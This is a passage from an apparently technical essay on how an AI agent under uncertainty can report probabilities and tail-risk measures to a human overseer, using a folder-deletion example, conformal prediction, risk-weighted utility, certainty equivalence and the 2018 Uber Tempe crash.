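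It works only if the agent and the overseer mean the same thing by "medium confidence". Hill proposes a common scale, but the IPCC's experience suggests that agreement is hard to reach. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) argues that neither a frequency nor a degree-of-belief reading fits all of the panel's likelihood terms. *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2025) responds to a critic who recommends rejecting a plan to make the panel's confidence and likelihood terms more systematic, and defends the plan.

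### Hedging until the claim is safe

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that scientists can also avoid verdicts by hedging a claim until its chance of being wrong no longer matters. They can give a range, say only what is possible, or make the claim conditional, as in "if you accept this error rate, then the substance is harmful". Unlike Jeffrey, he doesn't require them to give a probability. He defends the value-free ideal partly on democratic grounds, because he thinks elected institutions should set a society's goals rather than a handful of experts. For private decisions he appeals to personal autonomy, which would also favour letting the folder's owner decide how much risk to take with her data.

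An overseer needs only a range if every value in it leads to the same action. Suppose the agent reports that the chance of live data is between 0.5% and 3%. Across that range, an overseer with L = 5 should delete and one with L = 1,000 should ask. But an overseer with L = 10 has a cutoff of 1.8%, so her decision depends on where in the range the chance falls.

Betz quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas's objection that a statement of uncertainty may itself be wrong, and that treating this further uncertainty as unimportant is a moral judgement. Betz proposes hedging until no reasonable doubt remains. Ward and Creel, in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, reply that few useful claims would survive. A forecast that average surface temperature will change by between −5°C and 15°C over the next century is very safe, but a government could hardly plan with it. Ward and Creel also cite Zeynep Pamuk's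 point that removing values from advice can make it too complex for non-experts, and Daniel Hicks's point that deciding what counts as reasonable doubt is itself a value judgement.

These objections show that hedging doesn't remove every value judgement, but there is still a good case for it. Ward and Creel themselves recommend hedging when an unhedged claim would depend on standards that the public doesn't widely share. A range of 0.5% to 3% may depend on some choices by the agent's developer, but it leaves far more of the decision to the owner than "delete" does.

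### Classifiers with the stakes built in

Machine classifiers fit Rudner's description unusually well because developers can choose how heavily each kind of error counts in training. A bank that sorts loan applicants into high and low risk may fear bad loans more than lost customers. It can then penalise mislabelling high-risk applicants more heavily and get a different classifier from the same data. Counting all errors equally is also a value judgement. If 2% of folders are live, a program that labels every folder "stale" is right 98% of the time but misses every live one.

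Building in the costs can also distort a probability. A common training method penalises a model for giving a low probability to what turned out to be true. Suppose the developer multiplies the penalty by k whenever the folder was live. If the actual chance of live data is p, the model minimises its average penalty by reporting

q = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

With k = 19, a 2% chance is reported as 28%. The developer may intend this, since a reported 50% then corresponds to a real 5%, which is the right cutoff if missing a live folder is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. But an overseer who reads the 28% as an ordinary probability will be too cautious, and she can recover the 2% only if she knows k.

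Jeffrey's advice therefore has a direct counterpart in machine learning, which is to train the model to report undistorted probabilities and apply the losses afterwards. Omnipredictors, which serve many users with different losses, work the same way.

Developers still have to choose where a model's accuracy matters most when they train it. Squared error, a standard training measure, penalises a report of 0.01% when the truth is 2% about as much as a report of 50% when the truth is 52%. For an overseer with L = 1,000, the first mistake leads to a deletion that is 19.82 worse than asking, while the second changes nothing because she asks either way. A model with limited data or capacity can't be equally accurate everywhere, so the developer's choice of training measure favours some users over others, even if the model never gives a verdict.

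### When the agent must act at once

Suppose the owner is asleep and the agent has one minute to delete the folder or leave it alone, which is worth 0. The agent can't give her a probability and wait for her to decide, so it has to weigh the stakes itself. If she has told the agent her L, it can still use Jeffrey's second option, which is to make a separate decision for each case.

If the owner hasn't specified L, the agent can estimate it. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that L is 5 and a 10% chance that L is 1,000, whether or not the folder is live. The average loss is 104.5, so at a 2% chance of live data, deleting is worth 1 − 0.02 × 105.5, or −1.11, and the agent should leave the folder alone. If it had used only the most likely value of L, it would have deleted the folder. The agent is weighing the stakes using its estimate of the owner's stakes, which she can later correct if it is wrong.

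Having to act doesn't force the agent to treat its best guess as true. Jeffrey illustrates this with a skater who is 80% sure that the ice on a lake will hold. She can't arrange to fall in only part way if it breaks, but stepping onto the ice doesn't make her certain. Similarly, an agent can delete a folder and still pass on its 2% estimate for later decisions.

### When the agent chooses the outcomes

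The doctor and vet in Jeffrey's example know which hypothesis they are asking about, but an agent often chooses the hypotheses as well. An overseer can't weigh an outcome if she hasn't thought of it and the agent hasn't listed it.

Suppose the agent accurately reports a 98% chance that the folder is stale and a 2% chance that it is live. It leaves out a 0.5% chance that the folder is stale but contains records that a court has ordered the company to keep. Deleting those records would mean a loss of 1,000. With L = 5 for live data, the reported probabilities give deletion an expected value of 0.88. Including the court order changes this to 0.975 − 0.1 − 5, or about −4.1, so the outcome the agent left out should decide whether to delete the folder.

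No agent can list everything, so it needs a rule for what to leave out, and a sensible rule has to consider losses as well as probabilities. This is Rudner's argument applied to the list instead of the verdict. Value judgements are also harder to spot in such a rule. Ward and Creel cite Rune Nyrup's observation that values influence so many research choices that scientists don't notice all of them, and an agent's developers are unlikely to do better.

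The owner can reduce the problem by listing what she cares about losing before the agent starts, such as live data, legal records and the only copy of a password. The agent then has to give a probability for each loss, even when it is small. It can also add serious outcomes that she didn't list, along with a probability for "something else". She can't judge how bad "something else" would be without knowing what it might be, but a high probability would give her a reason to ask.

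## Measures of tail risk and what each leaves out

A full list of outcomes and probabilities can be too long for a busy owner to read. A risk measure condenses it into one number, which can reflect both how large the losses could be and how likely they are. Banks have long used such numbers, and engineers now use them to plan robots' movements. Any such number still leaves out information, and what it leaves out depends on the measure.

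Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions. Action A has a 3% chance of losing 10, and action B has a 0.8% chance of losing 1,000. Otherwise, neither loses anything.

### Five ways to score the same two actions

Let X be the loss. The expected loss is its expected value:

E[X] = Σ P(X = x) · x, summed over all losses x.

It is 0.3 for A and 8 for B. A certain loss of 8 would get the same score as B.

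Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that an action doesn't exceed with a chosen probability, such as 99%. If α is the remaining share of cases, here 1%, then

VaR_α(X) = the smallest z for which P(X ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α.

A has a 3% chance of a loss, which is above the 1% cutoff, so its 99% VaR is 10. B has only a 0.8% chance of a loss, so its 99% VaR is 0. An agent that minimises 99% VaR will choose B, the action that risks disaster, and would still choose it if the possible loss were a billion.

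Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which bank regulators call expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst α share of cases. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, give a formula that also works when losses come in large jumps:

CVaR_α(X) = min over z of { z + E[max(X − z, 0)] / α }.

For B, the best z is 0, and the formula gives a CVaR of 8 / 0.01, or 800. The worst 1% of cases is made up of the 0.8% of all cases with a loss of 1,000 and another 0.2% with no loss. For A, the best z is 10 and the CVaR is also 10, because every case in the worst 1% has a loss of 10.

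Acerbi (2001) warns in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* that, when the distribution has jumps, the average of all losses at least as large as the VaR can differ from the average of the worst cases. The difference is large for B. Its VaR is 0 and all its outcomes are at least 0, so this shortcut averages every outcome and gives 8. Averaging only the losses above the VaR gives 1,000.

Entropic risk makes the weight of a loss grow exponentially with its size:

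e_γ(X) = (1/γ) · ln E[e^(γX)].

The setting γ controls how quickly the weight grows. When γ is near zero, the measure is close to the expected loss, and as γ increases, it approaches the worst possible loss. For B, the measure is 13.7 at γ = 0.001 and 518 at γ = 0.01, so the choice of γ needs care.

Spectral risk ranks the cases from worst to best and takes a weighted average:

M_φ(X) = ∫ φ(p) · q(p) dp, from p = 0 to p = 1.

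Here q(p) is the loss that a share p of cases exceeds, and φ(p) is the weight on that loss. The weights must average 1. Equal weights give the expected loss, while a weight of 100 on the worst 1% and zero elsewhere gives the 99% CVaR. A designer who wants a measure halfway between the two can use a weight of 50.5 on the worst 1% and 0.5 on the rest.

| Measure | A: 3% chance of losing 10 | B: 0.8% chance of losing 1,000 |
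|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.3 | 8 |
| 99% VaR | 10 | 0 |
| 99% CVaR | 10 | 800 |
| Entropic risk, γ = 0.001 | 0.3 | 13.7 |
| Entropic risk, γ = 0.01 | 0.3 | 518 |
| Spectral risk, midpoint | 5.15 | 404 |

Another spectral measure, MINVAR, is easier to explain to a non-specialist. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) describes it as the expected largest loss in n independent tries. With n = 100, MINVAR is 9.5 for A and 552 for B. The leak@k score for unlearning has the same form.

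### Different risks with the same score

All the measures except VaR rank A as safer than B, but CVaR also leaves out information. An action that always loses 10 has the same 99% CVaR as A, because 99% CVaR depends only on the worst 1% of cases. The midpoint measure is 10 for that action and 5.15 for A.

CVaR also averages within the tail. A 1% chance of losing 800, a 0.8% chance of losing 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing 8,000 all have an expected loss of 8, a 99% VaR of 0 and a 99% CVaR of 800. If a loss of 8,000 would bankrupt a company, its owner could not tell from these figures which of the three risks could do so. Entropic risk at γ = 0.001 does distinguish them, with values of 12.2, 13.7 and 1,381.

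An overseer often can't work back from a score to the probability she needs. If the agent assumes a loss L of 5 for deleting live data, then deleting the folder with a 2% chance of live data has an expected loss of 0.1. An overseer who knows the assumed L can divide by 5 to recover the 2%. The 99% CVaR is 5, but it would be 5 for any probability from 1% to 100%, so she can't recover the 2% from it. If she knows that the true L is 1,000, she can use the 2% to correct the expected loss to 20, which she couldn't calculate from the CVaR.

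### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a good risk measure should have, and called measures with all four coherent. In terms of losses, they are:

- Monotonicity: if one action never loses more than another, its risk is no higher.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss of 5 adds 5 to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk.
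- Subadditivity: the risk of two actions together is no higher than the sum of their separate risks.

If a risk measure is subadditive, the sum of several agents' reported risks is an upper limit on their combined risk. Two independent copies of B, each with a CVaR of 800, have a combined CVaR of about 1,006, well below the sum of 1,600. VaR is not subadditive. Each copy has a 99% VaR of 0, but the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1.6%, so their combined VaR is 1,000.

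Expected loss and CVaR are coherent. Acerbi proved that a spectral measure is coherent exactly when its weights are never negative and never get smaller as the cases get worse. VaR does not meet this condition because it puts all its weight on a single point and none on worse cases.

Entropic risk isn't coherent either. At γ = 0.001, doubling B's loss to 2,000 raises its risk from 13.7 to 49.8, far more than double. Föllmer and Weber don't count this as a fault, because under a coherent measure a position with acceptable risk stays acceptable at any multiple of its size, which they find questionable. Losing 1,000 customer records may well be more than 1,000 times as bad as losing one. They therefore focus on convex measures, a broader class that includes entropic risk and still doesn't penalise spreading risk across different positions.

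Coherent measures can also allow for errors in the agent's probabilities. Any coherent measure is the highest expected loss over some set of probability distributions. For the 99% CVaR, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely as the agent believes. B's chance of losing 1,000 can then rise from 0.8% to 80%, which gives an expected loss of 800, equal to its CVaR. An overseer can read the CVaR as the most that B would lose on average if the agent had underestimated the probability of that loss by a factor of up to 100.

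Coherence doesn't settle what happens when an agent samples its actions. Suppose it picks at random between a command that always loses 10 and one with a 0.01% chance of losing 1,000. Each has a 99% CVaR of 10. Before the agent picks, however, its CVaR is 14.95, because the worst 1% of cases now combines the rare disaster with the certain loss. A guardrail that limits each command to a CVaR of 10 would approve both, although the agent's behaviour distribution as a whole exceeds the limit. Expected loss and entropic risk don't have this problem, since a random mixture never scores higher than its worst component. (Risk that builds up over many steps needs further measures, which Akella and colleagues call dynamic.)

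### Sending a set of possible states

An agent can also send a prediction set, which contains the true state with a chosen probability. A decider who cares about her average payoff generally needs the full posterior. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, proved that a set is enough for someone with a different aim, which is to maximise the payoff she can count on with a probability of at least 1 − α. If u(s, a) is the payoff of action a in state s, she wants the action with the highest

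V_α(a) = the largest v for which P(u(s, a) ≥ v) ≥ 1 − α.

This is VaR expressed in payoffs instead of losses. She can reach the best possible value by choosing a suitable set of outcomes, then taking the action with the highest worst-case payoff within that set.

Simeone gives a short proof for a single observation. Fix an action a and take any set C that contains the true state with a probability of at least 1 − α. Whenever the state is in C, the payoff is at least the worst one in C. That worst payoff is therefore guaranteed with the required probability, so V_α(a) can't be lower. Now take the particular set of all states in which a pays at least V_α(a). By definition this set has enough probability, and its worst payoff is at least V_α(a). Together the two steps give

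V_α(a) = max over C of min over s in C of u(s, a),

where C ranges over all sets with a probability of at least 1 − α. Choosing the best action on both sides gives the result.

The proof also shows that the best set depends on the payoffs and on the best action, so an agent that can construct the set already knows which action to recommend and could recommend it directly. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether one set can serve many risk-averse users with different payoffs, as an omnipredictor serves many users who care about averages. They show that if the receiver knows only the set and its guarantee, and α is below 50%, the worst-case rule gives her the best guarantee available.

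### The cutoff inside a prediction set

In the folder example, the smallest 95% set contains only "stale", because that state has probability 98%. The worst payoff from deleting is then 1, compared with 0.8 for asking, so an agent following the rule deletes. A 99% set must also contain "live", which makes the worst payoff from deleting −L, so the agent asks.

Neither answer depends on L. At L = 1,000, the 95% set leads the agent to delete, with an expected value of −19.02. At L = 5, the 99% set leads it to ask, which is worth 0.80, when deleting is worth 0.88. The set has a cutoff at α, as a flag does. Someone who cares about average payoffs can set α to 0.2 / (1 + L), the cutoff derived earlier, but then the agent needs to know L. The 95% set suits someone who cares only about the payoff she can count on 95% of the time, but few owners of live data would describe their aims that way.

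The guarantee can be weaker still when it holds only on average. Conformal prediction, a common way to build these sets from past data without knowing the true probabilities, usually guarantees only that the sets contain the truth in 99% of cases overall, which may not hold for cases like the one at hand. Suppose the chance of live data is 0.01% for a third of the folders, 2% for another third and 10% for the rest. The agent can leave "live" out of every set in the first two groups and miss only 0.67% of cases overall. It would then delete every folder with a 2% chance of live data, and the 99% guarantee would still be valid. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that average guarantees may not be enough in practice. They believe most of their results can be extended to guarantees for chosen groups of cases, but leave that to future work.

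The researchers tested policies on chest X-rays from patients who were healthy or had pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. Each policy chose between no action, antibiotics, quarantine and more testing. A policy that maximised expected payoff from calibrated forecasts chose no action for over 60% of the COVID-19 cases. The researchers' set-based policy, with α at 2%, reduced this share to below 10% and lowered the average payoff by less than 5%.

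The payoffs may explain much of the difference. Taking no action scored 10 for a healthy patient and 0 for one with COVID-19, while testing scored 4 and 8. If those are the only two possibilities, testing has the higher expected payoff only when the chance of COVID-19 is above 43%. If a missed case scored −100 instead of 0, testing would be better from about 5%. A hospital that considers missed cases disastrous could therefore make the expected-payoff policy more cautious by giving those cases a much lower score.

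### Optimising against a VaR limit

A poor risk measure does more damage when it limits an agent's choices than when it is only reported, because an agent that optimises within the limit will take the risks that the measure misses. Suppose an agent must keep its chance of losing more than 100 below 1%, and has time to remove only one of two hazards. The first carries a 2% chance of losing 150, and the second a 0.8% chance of losing 10,000. Without the limit, the agent would remove the second hazard and leave an expected loss of 3. But the remaining 2% chance of losing 150 would break the limit, so the agent removes the first hazard instead and leaves an expected loss of 80.

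Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, found the same pattern in a mathematical model of an investor who maximises expected utility but must keep wealth above a floor with a probability of at least 1 − α. This limit depends only on how often wealth falls below the floor, and money that arrives when markets have collapsed is the most expensive to secure in advance. The investor therefore does best by insuring against moderately bad outcomes and leaving the very worst ones, with a total probability of exactly α, uninsured. Paying for this insurance leaves the investor with less wealth in the uninsured cases than they would have without the limit.

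In Basak and Shapiro's numerical examples, losses in the worst cases were only 1% to 10% larger under the VaR limit than with no limit. When they capped the expected loss instead, the investor partly insured the worst cases too. Worst-case losses under the VaR limit were often two to ten times as large as under this cap, though the ratio depended heavily on how tight the cap was. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) found that adding sudden price jumps to the model moves the investor towards full insurance and eases the problem.

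According to the Financial Stability Institute's summary, *Revised market risk framework* (2017), weaknesses in the old rules left banks with far too little capital for their trading before the global financial crisis. In January 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with expected shortfall to capture tail risk. A later version of the rules, *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, kept expected shortfall for banks that use their own models.

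A drawback of CVaR is that it depends on the losses for which there is least data. If the agent lowers its estimate of the probability of B's disaster from 0.8% to 0.4%, the 99% CVaR falls from 800 to 400, while the VaR stays at 0. However, the VaR jumps to 1,000 once the estimate passes 1%. Föllmer and Weber note that CVaR is supposed to be sensitive to the tail.

### Risk-weighted utility and the case against it

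Risk measures raise the question of whether it can be rational to care about the tail beyond its effect on expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that it can. In her view, utilities describe how much someone values each outcome and probabilities describe how likely each one is, but neither describes how willing that person is to risk a bad outcome for the chance of a good one. She holds that reasonable people can differ in that willingness.

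Buchak adds a function r that transforms probabilities. With outcomes ordered from the worst, x_1, to the best, x_n, the risk-weighted expected utility of an action is

u(x_1) + Σ r(P(x_i or better)) · [u(x_i) − u(x_(i−1))], summed from i = 2 to n.

The calculation starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p². For the folder at L = 5, she would value deletion at −5 + 0.98² × 6, or 0.76, so she would ask, although deletion's expected value is 0.88. This r values an action at the expected worse result of two independent tries. With payoffs as utilities, it is the n = 2 case of MINVAR. Föllmer and Weber trace similar distortions of probability to the economist Menahem Yaari's 1987 work.

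The best-known evidence for such a theory is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility cannot produce both preferences, whatever utilities the amounts have, because the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. Buchak's theory allows both. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three amounts and r(p) = p², the certain $1 million has a value of 1 and the gamble 0.990. In the second choice, the chance of $5 million has a value of 0.020 and the chance of $1 million 0.012.

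Defenders of expected utility reply that well-chosen utilities already capture reasonable aversion to risk. For example, minimising entropic risk is the same as maximising expected utility when the disutility of a loss grows exponentially. The cautious folder owner also behaves almost exactly like an expected-value maximiser with L at about 10.9 instead of 5, so perhaps she dreads the loss more than she said. For the Allais choices, defenders can say that ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than ending up with nothing after a long shot. This makes the choices consistent with the theory, but someone who can redescribe outcomes freely can make almost any choice look consistent, so defenders need to limit redescription to differences that a person can reasonably care about.

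Under risk-weighted utility, an agent's choice can depend on how many decisions it evaluates together. With r(p) = p² and L = 5, an agent that considers 100 independent folders one at a time will ask about all of them, for a total value of 80. If it evaluates them as a batch, it will delete them all, because gains and losses partly even out and deletion is worth about 83. Under expected value, deletion is better either way. The designer of a risk-weighted agent therefore has to decide how much to include in one decision, as with a shared risk budget.

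Most people who use an agent have to let it take risks with their property. Buchak argues that someone who decides for another person should adopt that person's attitude to risk or, if it is unknown, the most cautious attitude within reason. If r(p) = p² is within reason, an agent that doesn't know its user's attitude should ask about the folder even at L = 5.

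## Acting on a best guess and acting on a distribution

Most agents have to act many times in a row while unsure what state the world is in. Planning with the whole distribution over states is hard. In *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) note that finding the best policy, or even one close to it, is PSPACE-hard, which puts it in a class of problems with no known efficient general method. A common shortcut is certainty equivalence, in which the agent reduces its beliefs to a single best estimate of the state, then chooses an action as if that estimate were certain to be true. In one important class of problems, this shortcut performs as well as planning with the whole distribution.

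### When the estimate is enough

Suppose a vehicle is x metres to the right of the centre of its lane, but its sensors are imprecise. Its belief about x has a mean of m and a variance (a measure of spread) of v. It can move u metres to the right, or to the left if u is negative. The cost is the square of the offset that remains plus the square of the movement, since sharp corrections are unpleasant. The expected cost is

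E[(x + u)² + u²] = (m + u)² + v + u².

The choice of u doesn't affect v, so uncertainty raises the cost but doesn't change the best movement, which is −m/2. If m is 2, the vehicle should move one metre to the left, just as it would if it were sure of its position.

Over many steps, it also matters whether actions affect how uncertain the agent will be later. In a linear system they don't, because each action shifts the whole distribution without widening or narrowing it, so the agent gains nothing by acting in order to learn. James (2012) explains in *Information States in Control Theory* that for linear systems with quadratic costs, like the one above, and Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, the best controller has two parts that engineers can design separately. A Kalman filter turns the observations into a mean and a variance, and the other part calculates the action from the mean. The economists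 Herbert Simon and Henri Theil published early versions of this result in the 1950s.

Such a controller needs only the mean. With Gaussian noise, the mean is also the most likely state, so passing on the argmax would work just as well. The folder case differs because its loss isn't quadratic and there is no state halfway between "stale" and "live" for the agent to act on.

### How much a best guess can cost

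Bozkurt and colleagues extend the idea to systems of any kind. Let π_t(s) be the best action at time t for an agent that can see the true state s. Let E_t be any method that turns the history h_t of observations and actions into a single estimated state. The certainty-equivalent policy is

μ_t(h_t) = π_t(E_t(h_t)).

The estimate can be the mean, the latest sensor reading or the most likely state. A policy that acts on the most likely state is called a most-likely-state rule.

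Such a policy is usually not the best one, but the researchers prove a limit on how much worse it can be. The limit depends on four quantities:

- η_t is the expected distance between the true state and the estimate, for the history that makes it largest.
- F^c_t(d) limits how much the cost of a step can change when the state changes by a distance d.
- F^P_t(d) limits how far the distribution of the next state can shift when the current state changes by d.
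- Lip(V_t) is the steepest rate at which the lowest achievable future cost, V_t, changes with the state.

With ε_t = F^c_t(η_t) and δ_t = F^P_t(η_t) + η_(t+1), the expected extra cost from time t to the final time T is at most

2 · { ε_t + Σ [δ_τ · Lip(V_(τ+1)) + ε_(τ+1)] }, summed from τ = t to T − 1.

The loss is therefore small if the estimates are accurate and if nearby states have similar costs and similar consequences.

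For a single decision, only 2ε_t remains. In the folder example, let the distance between "stale" and "live" be 1. With a 2% chance of live data, the estimate "stale" has an expected error of 0.02. The payoff from deleting differs by L + 1 between the two states, so the bound is 2 × 0.02 × (L + 1), which is 0.24 for L = 5 and 40.04 for L = 1,000. The actual loss from deleting instead of taking the best action is 0 for L = 5 and 19.82 for L = 1,000, so the bound is useful for the smaller L but not for the larger.

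These figures assume that the agent is at least as sure about every other folder as it is about this one. Because η_t comes from the worst history, a single folder with even odds would raise the bound to 6 at L = 5 for every folder, including those that are almost certainly stale.

A steep rise in cost also weakens the bound. Suppose a robot parks on a loading dock with an average position error of 2 cm, and falling off costs 1,000. If the cost rose evenly from 0 to 1,000 over ten metres, it would change by 1 per centimetre and the bound would be 4. If it rose over a single centimetre, the bound would be 4,000, which is more than the robot could lose. A robot that always parks far from the edge may still be safe, but the bound would remain 4,000 because it uses the steepest slope anywhere.

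Rare sensor failures can also account for most of the average error. Suppose a sensor is accurate to within 1 cm in 99% of readings and can be off by up to 10 metres in the rest. Its average error can be as large as 11 cm, with 10 cm of that coming from the 1% of bad readings.

### Paying to find out

Bozkurt and colleagues warn that certainty equivalence is the wrong approach for some problems. A certainty-equivalent policy will never take a sensing action that reveals the true state but carries a penalty, because an agent that already knew the state would gain nothing from it. In an earlier example, the agent could check whether the folder was live for a penalty of 0.15. The check was the best option when L = 1,000, but a certainty-equivalent agent would never run it.

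The tiger problem is a textbook example. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. The agent gets a reward of 10 for opening the safe door and a penalty of 100 for opening the other. It can also listen, for a penalty of 1, and hear a growl that comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time.

| Growls so far | Chance that the other door is safe | Value of opening it |
|---|---|---|
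| None | 50% (either door) | −45 |
| One | 85% | −6.5 |
| Two from the same side | 97.0% | +6.7 |
| Three from the same side | 99.5% | +9.4 |

After one growl, opening the other door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5. A second growl from the same side multiplies the odds by 0.85 / 0.15 again, which is enough to make opening worthwhile. A second growl from the opposite side would cancel the first.

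A most-likely-state rule opens a door immediately and never listens, because an agent that knew where the tiger was would open the safe door. At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, so the rule has to break a tie, and its choice has an expected reward of −45. Even if the agent heard the first growl without a penalty for listening, it would then open the door opposite the growl, for an expected reward of −6.5.

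An agent that uses the full distribution does much better. If the game ends when a door opens, the best plan is to listen until one side leads by three growls. This takes about 4.2 growls on average and is worth about 5.2 after subtracting the listening penalties. Stopping at a lead of two is worth about 4.0. After two matching growls, opening is worth 6.7, but continuing with the plan is worth 7.8.

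The plan works only if the agent remembers the earlier growls. A program that kept only its current best guess, "the tiger is probably on the left", could not determine when to stop listening, because that guess is the same after one growl as after three.

### Changing labels before the Tempe crash

In March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its final report as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News, the driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path".

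Streetsblog (2019) reported that the software kept changing its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. According to *Blind Spot*, a summary of the investigation, the system restarted its tracking with each new label, so it did not detect that she was moving into the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her as if she were stationary, then abandoned the plan when it identified a moving bicycle on a collision course. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds and about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds.

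The system discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was moving, however it classified her. It also predicted her path from one label at a time, which can hide risk. As an invented example, suppose a system gives 40% to "vehicle", 30% to "bicycle" and 30% to "unknown", and that the chances of such objects entering the car's lane are 1%, 30% and 20%. The risk is 1% if the system uses only the most likely label, but 15.4% if it averages over all three, weighted by their probabilities.

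A full distribution might not have been enough, though. The NTSB found that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", as quoted by Streetsblog. If a system's list of possibilities leaves out people crossing outside a crosswalk, it can't account for them by reweighting the other possibilities.

The investigators also found causes unrelated to labels. The safety driver was watching a video on a mobile device, Fortune (2019) reported, and Uber had cut the number of drivers per car from two to one less than five months earlier. The test unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber had switched off the Volvo's automatic braking because it was incompatible with the test system, according to Streetsblog. It had also disabled the test system's emergency manoeuvres because they were erratic, according to *Blind Spot*. IEEE Spectrum's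 *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* adds that Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and that Arizona had collected no safety information from the companies testing there.

Uber told the NTSB that, by its own estimate, its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber had changed many things by then, so the figure doesn't show how much the labels and lost history contributed to the crash.

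### Why a cautious agent needs to know its past losses

The agents so far have tried only to minimize average loss. Akella and colleagues describe a rescue robot in rubble that may take a route that ends the mission if it plans by averages, but may find no acceptable route if it plans for the worst case. A risk-sensitive controller is a compromise that gives extra weight to large losses. It needs more than beliefs about the current state.

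An agent that minimises expected cost can ignore what it has already lost, because

E[past cost + future cost] = E[past cost] + E[future cost],

and nothing it does now changes the first term. Laschos, Seidel and Obermayer (2019), in *Multivariate Utility Optimization*, credit this property of averages with making beliefs about the state sufficient for such an agent. The sum no longer separates in this way when harm isn't proportional to the total cost.

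Suppose an agent has been tidying a project. Nobody has checked the damage so far, which is equally likely to be 0 or 8. The project is also equally likely to be in a good or a bad state. The next step adds 3 to the damage if the state is bad and nothing if it is good. Total damage above 10 counts as a disaster.

| The past cost of 8 goes with | Possible totals after the step | Chance of disaster | Expected total |
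|---|---|---|---|
| the bad state | 0 or 11 | 50% | 5.5 |
| either state equally | 0, 3, 8 or 11 | 25% | 5.5 |
| the good state | 3 or 8 | 0 | 5.5 |

In the first row, an agent that has misread a date format has probably done damage already and is about to do more.

If the agent also has a safe alternative that costs 2 in either state, choosing it keeps the total from going above 10. The alternative's expected total is 6, so an agent that minimises expected cost will take the risky step in every row. An agent that wants to avoid disaster should choose the alternative in the first row and the risky step in the last. In both rows, the agent considers the two states equally likely and the two past costs equally likely. Reporting these probabilities separately is therefore not enough, because the right choice depends on how the state and the past cost are correlated.

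Bäuerle and Rieder (2015), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, prove a general result for agents that minimise the expected value of U(total cost), where U is any continuous, increasing function. (A sharp limit at 10 isn't continuous, but a steep enough U comes close.) Besides what it can see and the time, such an agent needs only the joint distribution μ(y, s) of the hidden state y and the accumulated cost s. After it takes action a and what it sees changes from x to x′, it updates this distribution by

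μ′(y′, s′) ∝ Σ q(x′, y′ | x, y, a) · μ(y, s), summed over all y and s for which s + c(x, y, a) = s′.

Here q gives the probability of the next observation and hidden state, c is the cost of the step, and ∝ means the agent rescales the results so they add up to 1.

If costs don't depend on the hidden state, the agent can add them up itself, so it needs to track only its beliefs about the state and the total cost so far. Spending on computing time is usually a cost of this kind, but damage that nobody has noticed yet is not. Laschos and colleagues point out that the running total matters even to an agent that can see the true state. In a project known to be in the bad state, the risky step is a disaster if the past cost is 8 and harmless enough if it is 0.

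### Estimates that already include the stakes

The calculation is simpler for an agent that minimises entropic risk, the measure in which the weight of a loss grows exponentially. Since

e^(γ(past + future)) = e^(γ · past) · e^(γ · future),

the agent can fold its past costs into the weights it gives to the states:

w(y) ∝ Σ e^(γs) · μ(y, s), summed over all past costs s.

These weights are an example of an information state, a summary of the history that contains everything the controller needs for its objective. With γ = 0.1, a past cost of 8 multiplies a state's weight by e^0.8, or about 2.2. The bad state's weight is therefore 69% in the first row of the table and 31% in the last. The safe alternative has the lower entropic risk when that weight is above 63%, so the agent chooses it in the first row and takes the risky step in the last.

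The probability of the bad state is 50% throughout. An overseer who read the 69% as a probability would make the same kind of error as one who read the 28% from a classifier with built-in costs as a probability. James notes that the cost of the task enters the filter, so estimation is no longer separate from control. An agent that uses these weights internally should also report its ordinary probabilities.

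Something similar happens to certainty equivalence. The mathematician Peter Whittle showed that a version of it survives for linear systems with Gaussian noise when the agent minimises the entropic risk of a quadratic cost. Hammoud, Jordana and Righetti (2021), in *iRiSC*, explain how it works. The controller still acts on a single state, but for a cautious controller this is the state with the highest value of

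past cost + future cost − D / γ,

where D measures how implausible the state is given the observations. The chosen state is a compromise between what is likely and what would be expensive.

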